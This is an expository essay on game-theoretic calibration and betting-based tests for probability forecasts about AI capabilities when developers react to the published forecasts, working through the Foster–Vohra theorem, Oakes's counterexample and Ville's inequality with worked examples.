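# Game-theoretic calibration for forecasts of AI systems whose developers react to the forecasts

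## Forecasting AI systems whose developers read the forecasts

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that a company's next AI model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without help. A single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for the event either happening or not. Statisticians therefore judge forecasters on their records. Game-theoretic work on calibration treats building such a record as a game in which Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality produces the outcomes. The theory is meant to cover both the case where Reality follows a law of chance and the case where it may choose outcomes to make the forecasts look wrong.

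In forecasts of AI systems, the developer plays Reality, and it can read a forecast about its own models before it decides what to train, test and release. According to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a European Commission taskforce of companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has discussed how to estimate when AI systems might reach capability levels that pose systemic risks. One option discussed was to combine the companies' own estimates into a single industry view, which would make the developers both Forecaster and Reality.

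### Calibration, calibration error and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions when the forecast was p, the event happened in a share p of cases: about 60 of every 100 events forecast at 60%, about 90 of every 100 forecast at 90%. Calibration error measures how far a record falls short of this. Suppose a forecaster has made T forecasts and has used the value p on n(p) of those occasions, and the event then happened with frequency f(p). The definition is

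calibration error = Σ (n(p) / T) × |f(p) − p|

where the sum runs over every value p in the record.

A forecaster gives five events a 20% chance and another five an 80% chance. One of the first five happens, and three of the second five happen. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency exactly. The 80% forecasts are too high by 0.2, because only 60% of those events happened. They make up half of all the forecasts, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

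The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, compares each forecast p directly with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − y)² over the record, and lower is better. For the ten forecasts it is 0.22. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) splits this score into two parts, B = K + R. K is the calibration error with the gaps squared, here 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. R, the refinement score, is the average variance of the outcomes among occasions that received the same forecast, here 0.20. A low R means that the forecaster has sorted the occasions well, separating those on which the event happens from the rest.

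The split matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. Somebody who answered 40% all ten times would have had a calibration error of zero, since four of the ten events happened, but a slightly worse Brier score, 0.24. Foster and Hart give a starker example, a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown in 1998 that a forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

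### Why track records need a stable process

In the ten-forecast record, three of the five events forecast at 80% happened; four would have matched the forecasts exactly. If each event really had an 80% chance and none affected another, three or fewer would happen about 26% of the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence. Calculations like this usually assume that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die.

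The textbook confidence interval for a success rate shows where the assumption enters. Given N outcomes and an observed rate r, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / N)

The square root is the standard error for an average of N independent draws with a common success rate. If outcomes tend to rise and fall together, the effective sample size is smaller than N. If the rate drifts, there is no single rate for the interval to contain. Even without these problems, the formula is unreliable for small samples. For three events in five, it gives an interval from 17% to 103%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated AI test results that were exactly i.i.d. and found that, with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a simple test, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or a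 Bayesian one. These correct the small-sample problem but still assume independent draws with one success rate.

A weaker assumption can give some of the same assurance. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) treats the observed record as a sample from a finite population of forecasts. If forecasts in the whole population are too high by 0.2 on average, at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 forecasts would show an average error below 0.05. This upper bound falls to 0.4% for samples of 500, but it is 89% for samples of ten, which gives no protection. A long calibrated record therefore indicates future calibration, but only, as Höltgen says, on sets that one can think of as drawn from the same population.

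Standard methods for comparing two forecasters work only under certain conditions. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that the widely used Diebold–Mariano test requires stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern of the outcomes stays the same over time. The Giacomini–White test allows for shifts in that pattern but requires mixing, meaning that the influence of the distant past fades. Choe and Ramdas offer a method based on betting that requires neither condition.

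Perdomo and Recht (2025) point out in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that using a past frequency to predict the future requires assuming that the process behind it will stay stable, and that no statistic of the past record can settle whether it will. The assumption is reasonable for rain, at least over a few years, because the weather does not depend on what the forecaster publishes.

### Three ways a developer can upset the record

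A developer may train towards the forecast. Once a prominent forecast names a benchmark score and a date, the score can become a goal for engineers and a promise to investors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, cites Moore's Law as a precedent. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a roadmap for the industry, and Moore came to regard it as more or less self-fulfilling. But if reaching a capability would prompt regulators to intervene, a developer has a reason to train the capability out, or at least to stop short of it. In both cases, publishing the forecast changes the probability of the event.

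Many AI forecasts concern whether a model will be released by a certain date, and the developer also chooses that date. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its latest model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Both companies gave safety as their reason, so these cases show only that developers can change their schedules, not that they do so in response to forecasts. A six-week delay can change the answer to a forecasting question from "yes" to "no", and if a model is never released, a question about it may have no public answer.

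A developer can also choose which results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that tested several private versions of a model on a public ranking and could then publish the best score. Meta tested 27 before one release. Choosing the best of that many scores distorts the record even if each test is run honestly. If each version had a 5% chance of exceeding a given score by luck, the best of 27 independent versions would exceed it about 75% of the time. A forecaster with a sound estimate of the models' abilities would then look badly calibrated against the published results.

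Theorists call Reality an adaptive adversary when it chooses each outcome to make the forecasts fail, after seeing the past and perhaps the current forecast. Developers seldom have that aim. A company might delay a model for safety reasons, for example. The adversary is still useful as a worst case, because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against a developer with milder or mixed motives.

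### A stylised case: the quarterly threshold forecast

In a simplified case, a forecaster starts each quarter by publishing the probability that a developer's newest model will cross a fixed dangerous-capability threshold before the quarter ends. A regulator acts whenever the forecast is 50% or more, for instance by requiring outside tests before release. The developer sees the forecast and the regulator's decision, then decides what to train, what to test and when to release. At the end of the quarter, the outcome is 1 if the reported result is above the threshold and 0 if it is not.

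The developer might ignore the forecasts, or it might hold back only in quarters when the forecast is high, in which case publishing a high forecast would help prevent the event.

The case has to repeat because calibration describes a series of forecasts, not a single one. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can yet check forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive, because its arrival is a one-time event that has not happened. A question asked every quarter does produce a record, but only forty forecasts in ten years.

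### What "valid" may mean

If the regulator asks whether the quarterly forecasts are valid, "valid" could refer to at least four properties, and forecasts can have some of them without the others.

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among the quarters with a forecast of 30%, for example, the model crossed the threshold in about 30%. Calibration does not show which quarters within such a group were the dangerous ones.

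**Surviving bets.** Skeptic starts with one unit of money and may never go into debt. Before each outcome, Skeptic may buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if the event happens, at a price equal to the forecast. If Skeptic grows rich, the forecasts were wrong in a way Skeptic could exploit, and Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against them. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) calls a forecaster successful if Skeptic does not become infinitely rich, an idealisation that assumes the game never ends. Betting can expose faults that calibration misses. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who announces 50% every day is calibrated, but a Skeptic who spots the pattern and stakes everything each time doubles the money daily and has 1,024 units after ten days.

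Testing forecasts by betting also suits someone who checks the record every quarter. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) recommends e-values, measures of evidence closely related to Skeptic's capital, because unlike classical calibration tests, they stay valid under continuous monitoring and at any stopping point.

**Reflecting knowledge.** Here the regulator wants forecasts that come from an understanding of AI systems. Foster and Hart mention a forecaster who announces 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. This forecaster knows exactly when it will rain, so the refinement score is a perfect 0, but the forecasts are miscalibrated, and a Skeptic who buys the 75% tickets gains a third of the stake every time. Conversely, a forecaster who follows a procedure that guarantees calibration can ignore everything known about the subject and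 still match the frequencies.

**Being useful for decisions.** Höltgen gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and going without one in the rain is a loss of 3. The sensible rule is to carry it whenever the forecast exceeds 25%, and if the forecasts are calibrated at each value, this rule gives a lower total loss than any other single cut-off. By the same reasoning, the regulator's 50% suits somebody for whom a needless intervention and a missed danger are equally bad. *U-Calibration* (2023) covers the harder case in which the forecaster does not know the user's losses. It measures regret, which is how much worse a person does by acting on the forecasts than by making the best single choice in hindsight. With good forecasts, regret grows more slowly than the number of forecasts.

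Researchers disagree about how much calibration helps with decisions. Perdomo and Recht, as Höltgen quotes them, think it is useful for communication and little else. Höltgen replies that if two forecasters separate the cases equally well, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions. That seems right for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. The regulator's case is different because acting on the forecast gives the developer a reason to change its behavior.

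### Four views

There are four main views on what the regulator can expect. The first, which goes back to Foster and Vohra, is that a forecaster can keep calibration error small whatever the developer does, and so can promise in advance that the forecast probabilities will closely match the observed frequencies. The second, from Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, is that forecasts should be tested by betting against them. Their approach also leads to a way of choosing forecasts so that no continuous betting strategy (one whose stakes change only slightly when the forecast does) can profit. The third view is more sceptical and holds that an ignorant forecaster can pass many such tests whatever the outcomes, so passing does not show knowledge. On the fourth view, these forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of the event, and the forecaster's job is to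 find a number that will still be right once the developer has read it.

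## The view that calibration can be guaranteed whatever the outcomes

### A Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Anyone who forecasts by the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated. Dawid proved this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) for a weather forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Each evening the forecaster updates these probabilities using the weather so far and announces the resulting probability of rain tomorrow.

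Somebody then picks days on which to check the forecasts. The choice may depend on anything known the evening before, including the forecast itself, but not on whether it rained the next day. Let f be the share of wet days among the days picked so far, and π the average forecast for those days. Dawid's theorem states that if the checker never stops picking days, then, with probability one,

f − π → 0

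Checking the days with a forecast close to 30% tests ordinary calibration. Checking only days that follow a wet day is a stricter test, which the forecaster must also expect to pass.

The probability in this theorem is the forecaster's own. A forecaster in a desert who is convinced that an independent toss of a fair coin decides whether each day is wet will announce 50% every evening and feel certain that half the days will be wet. Dawid pointed out that if 80% of a long run of temperatures came out above the announced medians, a forecaster who kept to the initial beliefs would have to dismiss this as bad luck, because those beliefs ruled out miscalibration. Correcting later forecasts because of this record would contradict those beliefs.

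If the forecaster's initial beliefs include the true probability law of the weather, then under mild conditions the forecasts become calibrated in fact, not only in the forecaster's opinion. It is hard to say what range of laws the beliefs would have to include when the forecasts are about a developer that reads them.

Dawid doubted that any set of beliefs could give calibrated forecasts for every sequence of outcomes, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can.

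### How to make any deterministic forecaster fail

Oakes imagined a Reality whose probabilities depend on the forecast. After a forecast of x, the event happens with probability

x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is more than ½.

A forecast of 30% makes the probability 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%. No forecast equals the probability it produces, so no forecast can match its observed frequency in the long run. But a forecaster who accepts small errors can come close by announcing 51% every time, which results in a frequency of 49%.

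A blunter rule does far more damage. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, credits the argument to Oakes and notes that Dawid gave a different proof, also in 1985. Reality chooses

y = 1 if p < 0.5, and y = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

The event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and does not happen otherwise, so the gap between frequency and forecast is 0.5 when the forecast is 50% and larger for any other forecast. The calibration error is a weighted average of these gaps, so it is at least 0.5 after any number of rounds. The forecaster gets an error of exactly 0.5 only by announcing 50% every time.

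In the quarterly case, where the regulator acts on forecasts of 50% or more, the developer can produce this result without malice. It may have purely commercial reasons to let its model cross the threshold whenever the regulator leaves it alone, and to keep the model below the threshold whenever the regulator steps in. A developer that does this is following the blunt rule exactly.

A deterministic forecaster always makes the same forecast after the same past. Someone who knows the method can therefore work out the first forecast, choose the first outcome against it, work out the second forecast, and continue in this way to write down the whole sequence of outcomes before the forecaster publishes anything.

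### The Foster–Vohra theorem

The way out is to let chance pick the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, described forecasting as a game against Nature, which the forecaster loses without randomising and wins with it. In the version that Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, set out, each round has three steps:

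1. Forecaster looks at all past forecasts and outcomes, then assigns probabilities to possible forecasts. An example would be an equal chance of announcing 45% or 55%.
2. Reality chooses the outcome. It has seen the same past, and it may know Forecaster's method, in which case it also knows the probabilities from the first step.
3. A random draw picks the forecast, and both players see the forecast and the outcome.

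Reality is an adaptive adversary here. It sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*).

Let K(T) be the calibration error after T rounds. In the form that Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give it, the theorem states that for every ε > 0 Forecaster has a randomised method with

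lim sup (T → ∞) of [ sup E[K(T)] ] ≤ ε

The inner supremum is taken over everything Reality might do. The expectation E averages only over Forecaster's own random draws, because the theorem assigns no probabilities to the outcomes. Because the supremum is taken before the limit, a single number of rounds is enough for every possible Reality, and Forecaster can state it in advance. Foster and Hart also show that the error becomes small with probability one, not just on average.

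Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) states their result with squared gaps and explicitly allows outcomes to depend on earlier forecasts and outcomes. The theorem therefore covers both a sequence of outcomes that is already fixed, as the weather might be, and a developer that studies last year's forecasts and changes its plans in response. It does not cover a developer that sees the forecast drawn for the current round before settling the outcome, since such a developer could return to the blunt rule and hold the error at 0.5 or more.

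For a deterministic forecaster there is no draw to hide, which is why even a sequence fixed in advance can defeat one.

### The minimax proof

The shortest proof of the theorem uses a result about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Sergiu Hart found this proof in 1995 and wrote it up formally in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022).

Two restrictions make the game finite. Forecaster must choose each forecast from N values, the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 100%. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The game also stops after T rounds. Forecaster then loses an amount equal to the calibration error, and Reality gains that amount.

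Now suppose Reality has to announce its whole strategy before the game starts. The strategy may involve chance and may react to everything in earlier rounds. But Forecaster knows the strategy and can therefore work out the probability q of the event before each round and announce the nearest permitted value. If q is 37%, the forecast is 35%.

The calibration error in this easy case comes from rounding and from luck. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2N), because no probability is further than that from a midpoint. Luck matters because events with known probabilities do not happen in exactly the expected numbers. If Forecaster has used a value n times, the number of events typically differs from the expected number by at most √n / 2. Adding this up over all N values and dividing by T gives at most ½ × √(N/T). When T = N³, that is another 1/(2N), and the total is

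1/(2N) + 1/(2N) = 1/N

So N³ rounds are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N.

Of course, a real developer does not announce its strategy. This is where von Neumann's minimax theorem comes in. It applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If Forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Reality could announce, the theorem says that Forecaster also has one randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them, without knowing which one Reality is using. In symbols,

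min over Forecaster, max over Reality, of E[K(T)] = max over Reality, min over Forecaster, of E[K(T)] ≤ 1/N

Forecaster commits to a strategy first on the left-hand side, and Reality does on the right. The two sides are equal by the theorem, so the bound already shown for the right-hand side in the easy case also holds for the left.

Foster and Vohra give the intuition in their 2011 paper. Suppose Nature had a randomised strategy that no forecaster could beat, and announced it. A forecaster could then use Nature's own probabilities as the forecasts.

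The proof also shows why the draw has to stay hidden. In the easy case, Forecaster works out q first and then announces a number close to it. If Reality could see the forecast before choosing, q would change with the number announced. Under the blunt rule, q is 1 for any forecast below 50% and 0 for any other, so even a forecaster who knew Reality's strategy perfectly could not announce a number closer than 0.5 to the probability it produces.

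This proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not help find one. Even if outcomes do not depend on the forecasts, a forecaster with ten permitted values and ten rounds has 10^1,023 deterministic rules to choose from, by Foster and Vohra's way of counting. The minimax strategy is some random mixture of these rules.

### A method that works by hand

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave a forecasting rule that needs only a tally of past results. Several other proofs that calibration can be guaranteed already existed, but this rule was simple and never had to randomise between forecasts that were far apart.

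Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as forecasts. Interval i runs from (i − 1)/m to i/m. Suppose that Forecaster has used its midpoint n(i) times in T rounds and that the event then happened with frequency f(i). If the frequency is above the interval, the forecast has an excess of events. If the frequency is below the interval, the forecast has a deficit. Foster measures these by

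excess e(i) = (f(i) − i/m) × n(i)/T

deficit d(i) = ((i − 1)/m − f(i)) × n(i)/T

A midpoint that Forecaster has never used counts as being on target. Before each round, Forecaster does one of two things:

- If the frequency for some midpoint lies inside its interval, Forecaster announces that midpoint.
- If there is no such midpoint, Forecaster finds two neighbouring intervals, the lower with an excess e and the upper with a deficit d. Forecaster then announces the upper midpoint with probability e/(e + d) and the lower one with probability d/(e + d).

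Such a pair always exists when Forecaster needs it. No frequency is below 0 or above 1, so the lowest interval cannot have a deficit and the highest cannot have an excess. If every interval is off target, the lowest must have an excess and the highest a deficit, so somewhere an interval with an excess must sit directly below one with a deficit. Foster's printed rule pairs the wrong neighbours in the second case. Carvajal (2009) identified the error in *Statistical Calibration*, and the version above includes the correction.

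With m = 2, the two possible forecasts are 25% and 75%, and the border between their intervals is 50%. This grid is much too coarse for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Let E be the number of events minus the number of non-events after forecasts of 25%. Let D be the number of non-events minus the number of events after forecasts of 75%. E and D are proportional to the excess and the deficit. If both are positive, Forecaster announces 75% with probability E/(E + D).

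In the following six rounds, Reality knows the rule and tries to make Forecaster look bad. The draws in rounds 3, 5 and 6 are random and could have come out differently.

| Round | E and D before | Chance of announcing 75% | Outcome Reality chooses | Forecast drawn | E and D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | event | 25% | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | no event | 75% | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | event | 75% | 1, 0 |
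| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | no event | 75% | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | event | 25% | 2, 1 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | event | 75% | 2, 0 |

In round 1 both forecasts are on target because neither has a record, and Forecaster takes the lower one, 25%. Reality can predict this and makes the event happen. In round 2 only 75% is still on target, so Reality can predict the forecast again and prevents the event. After two rounds, each forecast has been wrong by 0.75, so the calibration error is 0.75.

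From round 3 on, Reality often has to guess the draw. In round 3 it guesses 25% and makes the event happen, but the draw is 75%. The event has now happened in one of the two rounds with a 75% forecast. That frequency of 50% is just inside the upper interval, so in round 4 Forecaster announces 75% without a random draw, and Reality prevents the event. Reality guesses right in round 5 and wrong in round 6.

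By the end, Forecaster has announced 25% twice, with an event both times, and 75% four times, with an event in two of those rounds. The calibration error is (2/6) × 0.75 + (4/6) × 0.25, or about 0.42. If Reality had seen every draw before choosing, it would have won all six rounds, and the error would have stayed at 0.75.

Round 6 also shows why Reality cannot keep doing this forever. Before the round, E² + D² = 5. If Reality makes the event happen, D falls to 0 with probability two-thirds, which lowers the sum to 4, or E rises to 3 with probability one-third, which raises the sum to 10. If Reality prevents the event, the sum rises to 8 with probability two-thirds or falls to 2 with probability one-third. The average is 6 in both cases, so the sum grows by exactly 1 on average whichever outcome Reality picks.

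The same is true of every round in which Forecaster randomises. When Forecaster does not randomise, the sum grows by at most 1 (counting a negative E or D as zero). The expected sum after T rounds is therefore at most T, so E and D are typically no larger than √T. After 10,000 rounds, they are typically no larger than 100, which is 1% of the number of rounds. In the long run, both frequencies end up inside their intervals or very close to them, unless Forecaster has rarely used that forecast.

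Foster's proof extends this to any number of intervals by using David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which covers games in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single one. Here the list contains the excess and the deficit for every interval. The theorem gives the condition under which a player can steer the average of these lists into a target region. The player must always have a mixture of moves whose expected result does not lead away from the target, whatever the opponent does. In Foster's proof, the target is the region where no excess or deficit is above zero. His odds satisfy the condition because the two neighbouring intervals share a border, so the expected harm to one tally cancels the expected benefit to the other.

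The remaining error comes from the width of the intervals. With m intervals, a frequency inside its interval can still be 1/(2m) from the midpoint, which is 0.25 for two intervals and 0.05 for ten. Foster and Hart have since found an even simpler rule, with forecasts at 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, that reduces the long-run error to 1/(2N). No method can guarantee a smaller error on that grid. For example, if the permitted forecasts are multiples of 10% and the event happens independently with probability 5% each time, every permitted forecast is off by at least five percentage points. V'yugin proved that an adversary can force some error on any grid of fixed spacing, even if the forecaster randomises. The forecaster has to keep refining the grid to eliminate the error.

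Forecaster needs to randomise very little if the grid is fine. With 100 intervals, for example, Forecaster might choose randomly between 44.5% and 45.5%. In Foster's words, the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

The rule does not depend on what the event is. Carvajal notes that the method responds to its past inaccuracies without drawing any information about the future from them. Hart (2022) calls the method "back-casting" in the lecture slides *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*.

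### Stronger versions and their use

A forecaster can be calibrated over a whole record and still miss obvious patterns, such as rain every other day. A stricter standard also requires calibration on chosen parts of the record. A regulator might want the forecasts to be calibrated in the quarters straight after a new release, or in those after the model had just crossed the threshold. Theorists call such a selection a checking rule. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that a randomised forecaster can satisfy any finite set of checking rules at once, whatever Reality does. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper describes a further result by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra, which covers every selection a computer program could make from past outcomes. The randomised forecaster passes these tests in the long run on every sequence, whereas Dawid's Bayesian only expected to pass tests like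 them.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) extends the approachability argument from yes-or-no outcomes to any finite number of outcomes, in a ten-line proof. A forecaster could therefore give a probability for each level on a scale of capabilities instead of for a single threshold.

Foster and Hart argue that calibration is valuable because it lets one group make the forecasts and another make the decisions. They describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was so badly calibrated that the staff who ordered stock had learned to buy more than it forecast. When the retailer switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the staff stopped making this adjustment. A regulator with a calibrated forecaster can likewise treat a forecast of 30% as a 30% chance, without first learning how the forecaster tends to err.

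The retailer's orders presumably had little effect on what customers wanted, though, whereas the regulator's decisions can change what the developer does.

### What the theorem assumes

The strength of this view is that it assumes little about the developer. Outcomes can depend on one another, as when one breakthrough leads to several more. The process that produces them can also change, as when the developer adopts new training methods or doubles its spending halfway through the record. The developer may even act in bad faith, knowing the forecasting method, remembering every past forecast and wanting to discredit the forecaster.

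The guarantee applies only to the record as a whole. After 10,000 rounds, fifty very bad forecasts in a row would add at most 0.005 to the calibration error. A good average over earlier models might do little to reassure a regulator who cares mainly about the latest generation.

The random draw must stay secret until the outcome is fixed. A forecaster could publish the odds and seal the drawn forecast until the end of the quarter, but then the regulator could not use it during the quarter. If the draw is between forecasts of 45% and 55% and the regulator acts at a threshold of 50%, its decision reveals which one was drawn. According to Hart's slides, nobody can guarantee calibration in the ordinary sense if forecasts leak or if the forecasting procedure is deterministic. Foster and Hart have a deterministic method that works even if forecasts leak, but it relies on a weaker definition of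 calibration, which pools forecasts that are close together.

Forecaster's tally must include a result from every round, and Reality may not choose which results count. Suppose the developer in the six-round example later withdrew the results of rounds 3 and 6, perhaps by declaring those tests faulty. Reality beat the forecast only in the other four rounds, which have a calibration error of 0.75. A developer that decides what to publish after seeing the forecasts therefore has much the same power as one that sees the forecasts before it acts.

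Randomisation needs many rounds to guarantee a small calibration error. Hart's bound gives an expected error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts, but only at most one third after the forty forecasts of the quarterly case.

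## The view that forecasts should be tested by betting against them

Unlike the Foster–Vohra theorem, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's approach makes no promise about how good the forecasts will be. It only tests them.

Vovk (2018), in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, treats a probability forecast as a statement about the world that observations can refute, unlike a decision, which can be good or bad but not true or false. In principle, the forecaster should agree in advance on a procedure for testing the forecast, because that procedure gives the forecast its empirical meaning.

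### The betting protocol

Skeptic starts with a capital of K(0) = 1. In the version that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, set out, round n has three moves:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p(n).
2. Skeptic buys s(n) tickets at the price p(n), or sells them if s(n) is negative.
3. Reality announces the outcome y(n), 1 or 0, which is also what each ticket pays.

Skeptic's capital is then

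K(n) = K(n − 1) + s(n) × (y(n) − p(n))

The rule against debt limits the number of tickets to

−K(n − 1) / (1 − p(n)) ≤ s(n) ≤ K(n − 1) / p(n)

With a capital of 1 and a forecast of 20%, for example, Skeptic can buy at most 5 tickets or sell at most 1.25.

Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality each see every earlier move, so Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. This would break the Foster–Vohra guarantee, but the betting protocol allows it from the start. Vovk and colleagues describe Skeptic as playing against a team of Forecaster and Reality, so a developer could play both of those roles.

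### A ten-round example

A forecaster gives a 20% chance, in each of ten quarters, that a developer's newest model will cross the threshold. Skeptic thinks the true chance is closer to 40% and spends 25% of the available capital on tickets every time. If the event happens, the capital doubles. If not, it falls by 25%. (If 40% were correct, no other fixed share would make the capital grow faster in the long run.)

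| Round | Capital before | Tickets bought | Outcome | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | no event | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | event | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.88 | event | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.75 | no event | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.81 | event | 4.50 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 5.63 | no event | 3.38 |
| 7 | 3.38 | 4.22 | event | 6.75 |
| 8 | 6.75 | 8.44 | event | 13.50 |
| 9 | 13.50 | 16.88 | no event | 10.13 |
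| 10 | 10.13 | 12.66 | event | 20.25 |

The event has happened six times, although the forecasts implied about two, and Skeptic now has 20.25. If 20% had been the right probability in every round, Skeptic's chance of ever reaching 20 would have been at most 5%.

### Ville's inequality

The 5% comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the forecasts are right, meaning that each event has probability p(n) given the information available just before its outcome. Then the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

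1. No bet has an expected profit. With probability p(n) Skeptic gains s(n) × (1 − p(n)), and with probability 1 − p(n) Skeptic loses s(n) × p(n). The two cancel out on average, so the expected capital after a round equals the capital before it.
2. Let Skeptic stop betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. Buying no tickets is a legal move, so step 1 still applies to every round, and the expected capital after N rounds is still 1.
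3. Let A be the probability that the capital has reached 1/α within N rounds. In those cases Skeptic holds at least 1/α, and in all other cases at least 0. The expected capital is therefore at least A/α. Since it equals 1, A is at most α.
4. This bound is the same for every N, however large, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

Step 3 depends on the rule against debt, because a Skeptic with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be practically certain to reach any target, even against perfect forecasts.

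The inequality covers all rounds at once, so the regulator may stop at any point. Ordinary tests do not allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps recalculating a p-value and stops once it looks significant is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

This freedom leaves the regulator with weaker evidence than an ordinary calculation would have given if the regulator had decided beforehand to check the record once, after ten rounds. With a true probability of 20%, six or more events in ten rounds happen only 0.64% of the time. But Skeptic could have matched this with a different strategy. A theorem of Ville's, cited by Vovk and colleagues, shows that for any pattern of outcomes with a probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that ends with more than 1/ε whenever the pattern appears.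 A strategy aimed at "six or more events in ten" would have ended with about 157, but it would have lost everything if the event had happened only five times.

Statisticians call a non-negative quantity an e-value if its expected value is at most 1 when the tested claim is true. In the example, Skeptic's capital is multiplied each round by 2 with probability 0.2 or by 0.75 with probability 0.8. The expected factor is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so each factor is an e-value. The capital, which is the running product of these factors, is an e-process because its expected value is at most 1 whenever Skeptic stops. One divided by an e-value gives a cautious p-value, here 1/20.25, or just under 5%. The average of several e-values for the same claim is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so a regulator can pool the results of several bettors.

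### What "right" means when the developer reacts

The test needs no i.i.d. assumption. The proof uses probability only in step 1, which concerns a single round, so the inequality holds as long as each forecast is right for its own round. The forecasts can differ from round to round and, as in the Foster–Vohra theorem, outcomes can depend on one another and the process behind them can change.

The information available just before the outcome includes the published forecast. So if the developer reacts to forecasts, betting tests whether the forecast is the right probability given that it has been published.

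Suppose a forecaster publishes 60% ten times. Each time, the regulator intervenes and the developer holds back, and the event happens only once. A Skeptic who foresaw this, and sold tickets as if the true chance were 10%, would multiply the capital by 2.25 in each round without an event and divide it by 6 in the round with one, ending with about 246 times the starting capital. The forecaster might object that the chance really was 60% before the forecast came out. The forecaster may be right, but these ten outcomes cannot test that claim because it concerns what would have happened without publication.

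The blunt rule from Oakes's argument also makes Skeptic rich. A Skeptic who knows the rule can stake everything on the event when the forecast is below 50% and everything against it otherwise, which at least doubles the capital every time. The test therefore works against a developer that defeats every deterministic forecaster, though it does not help the forecaster find better numbers. (This Skeptic's stakes jump at 50%; a forecaster can always beat a bettor whose stakes change gradually.)

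### What low capital means

A capital of 20 is evidence against the forecasts, but a capital of 1 or less may mean either that the forecasts are good or that Skeptic bets badly. In the ten-round example, a Skeptic who thought that 20% was too high, and bet as if the true chance were 10%, would have ended with 0.025. A Skeptic who staked everything on the event in round 1 would have gone bankrupt immediately. A Skeptic who is unsure which strategy to use can divide the starting money between them. Splitting it equally between the 40% and 10% strategies would have produced 10.14.

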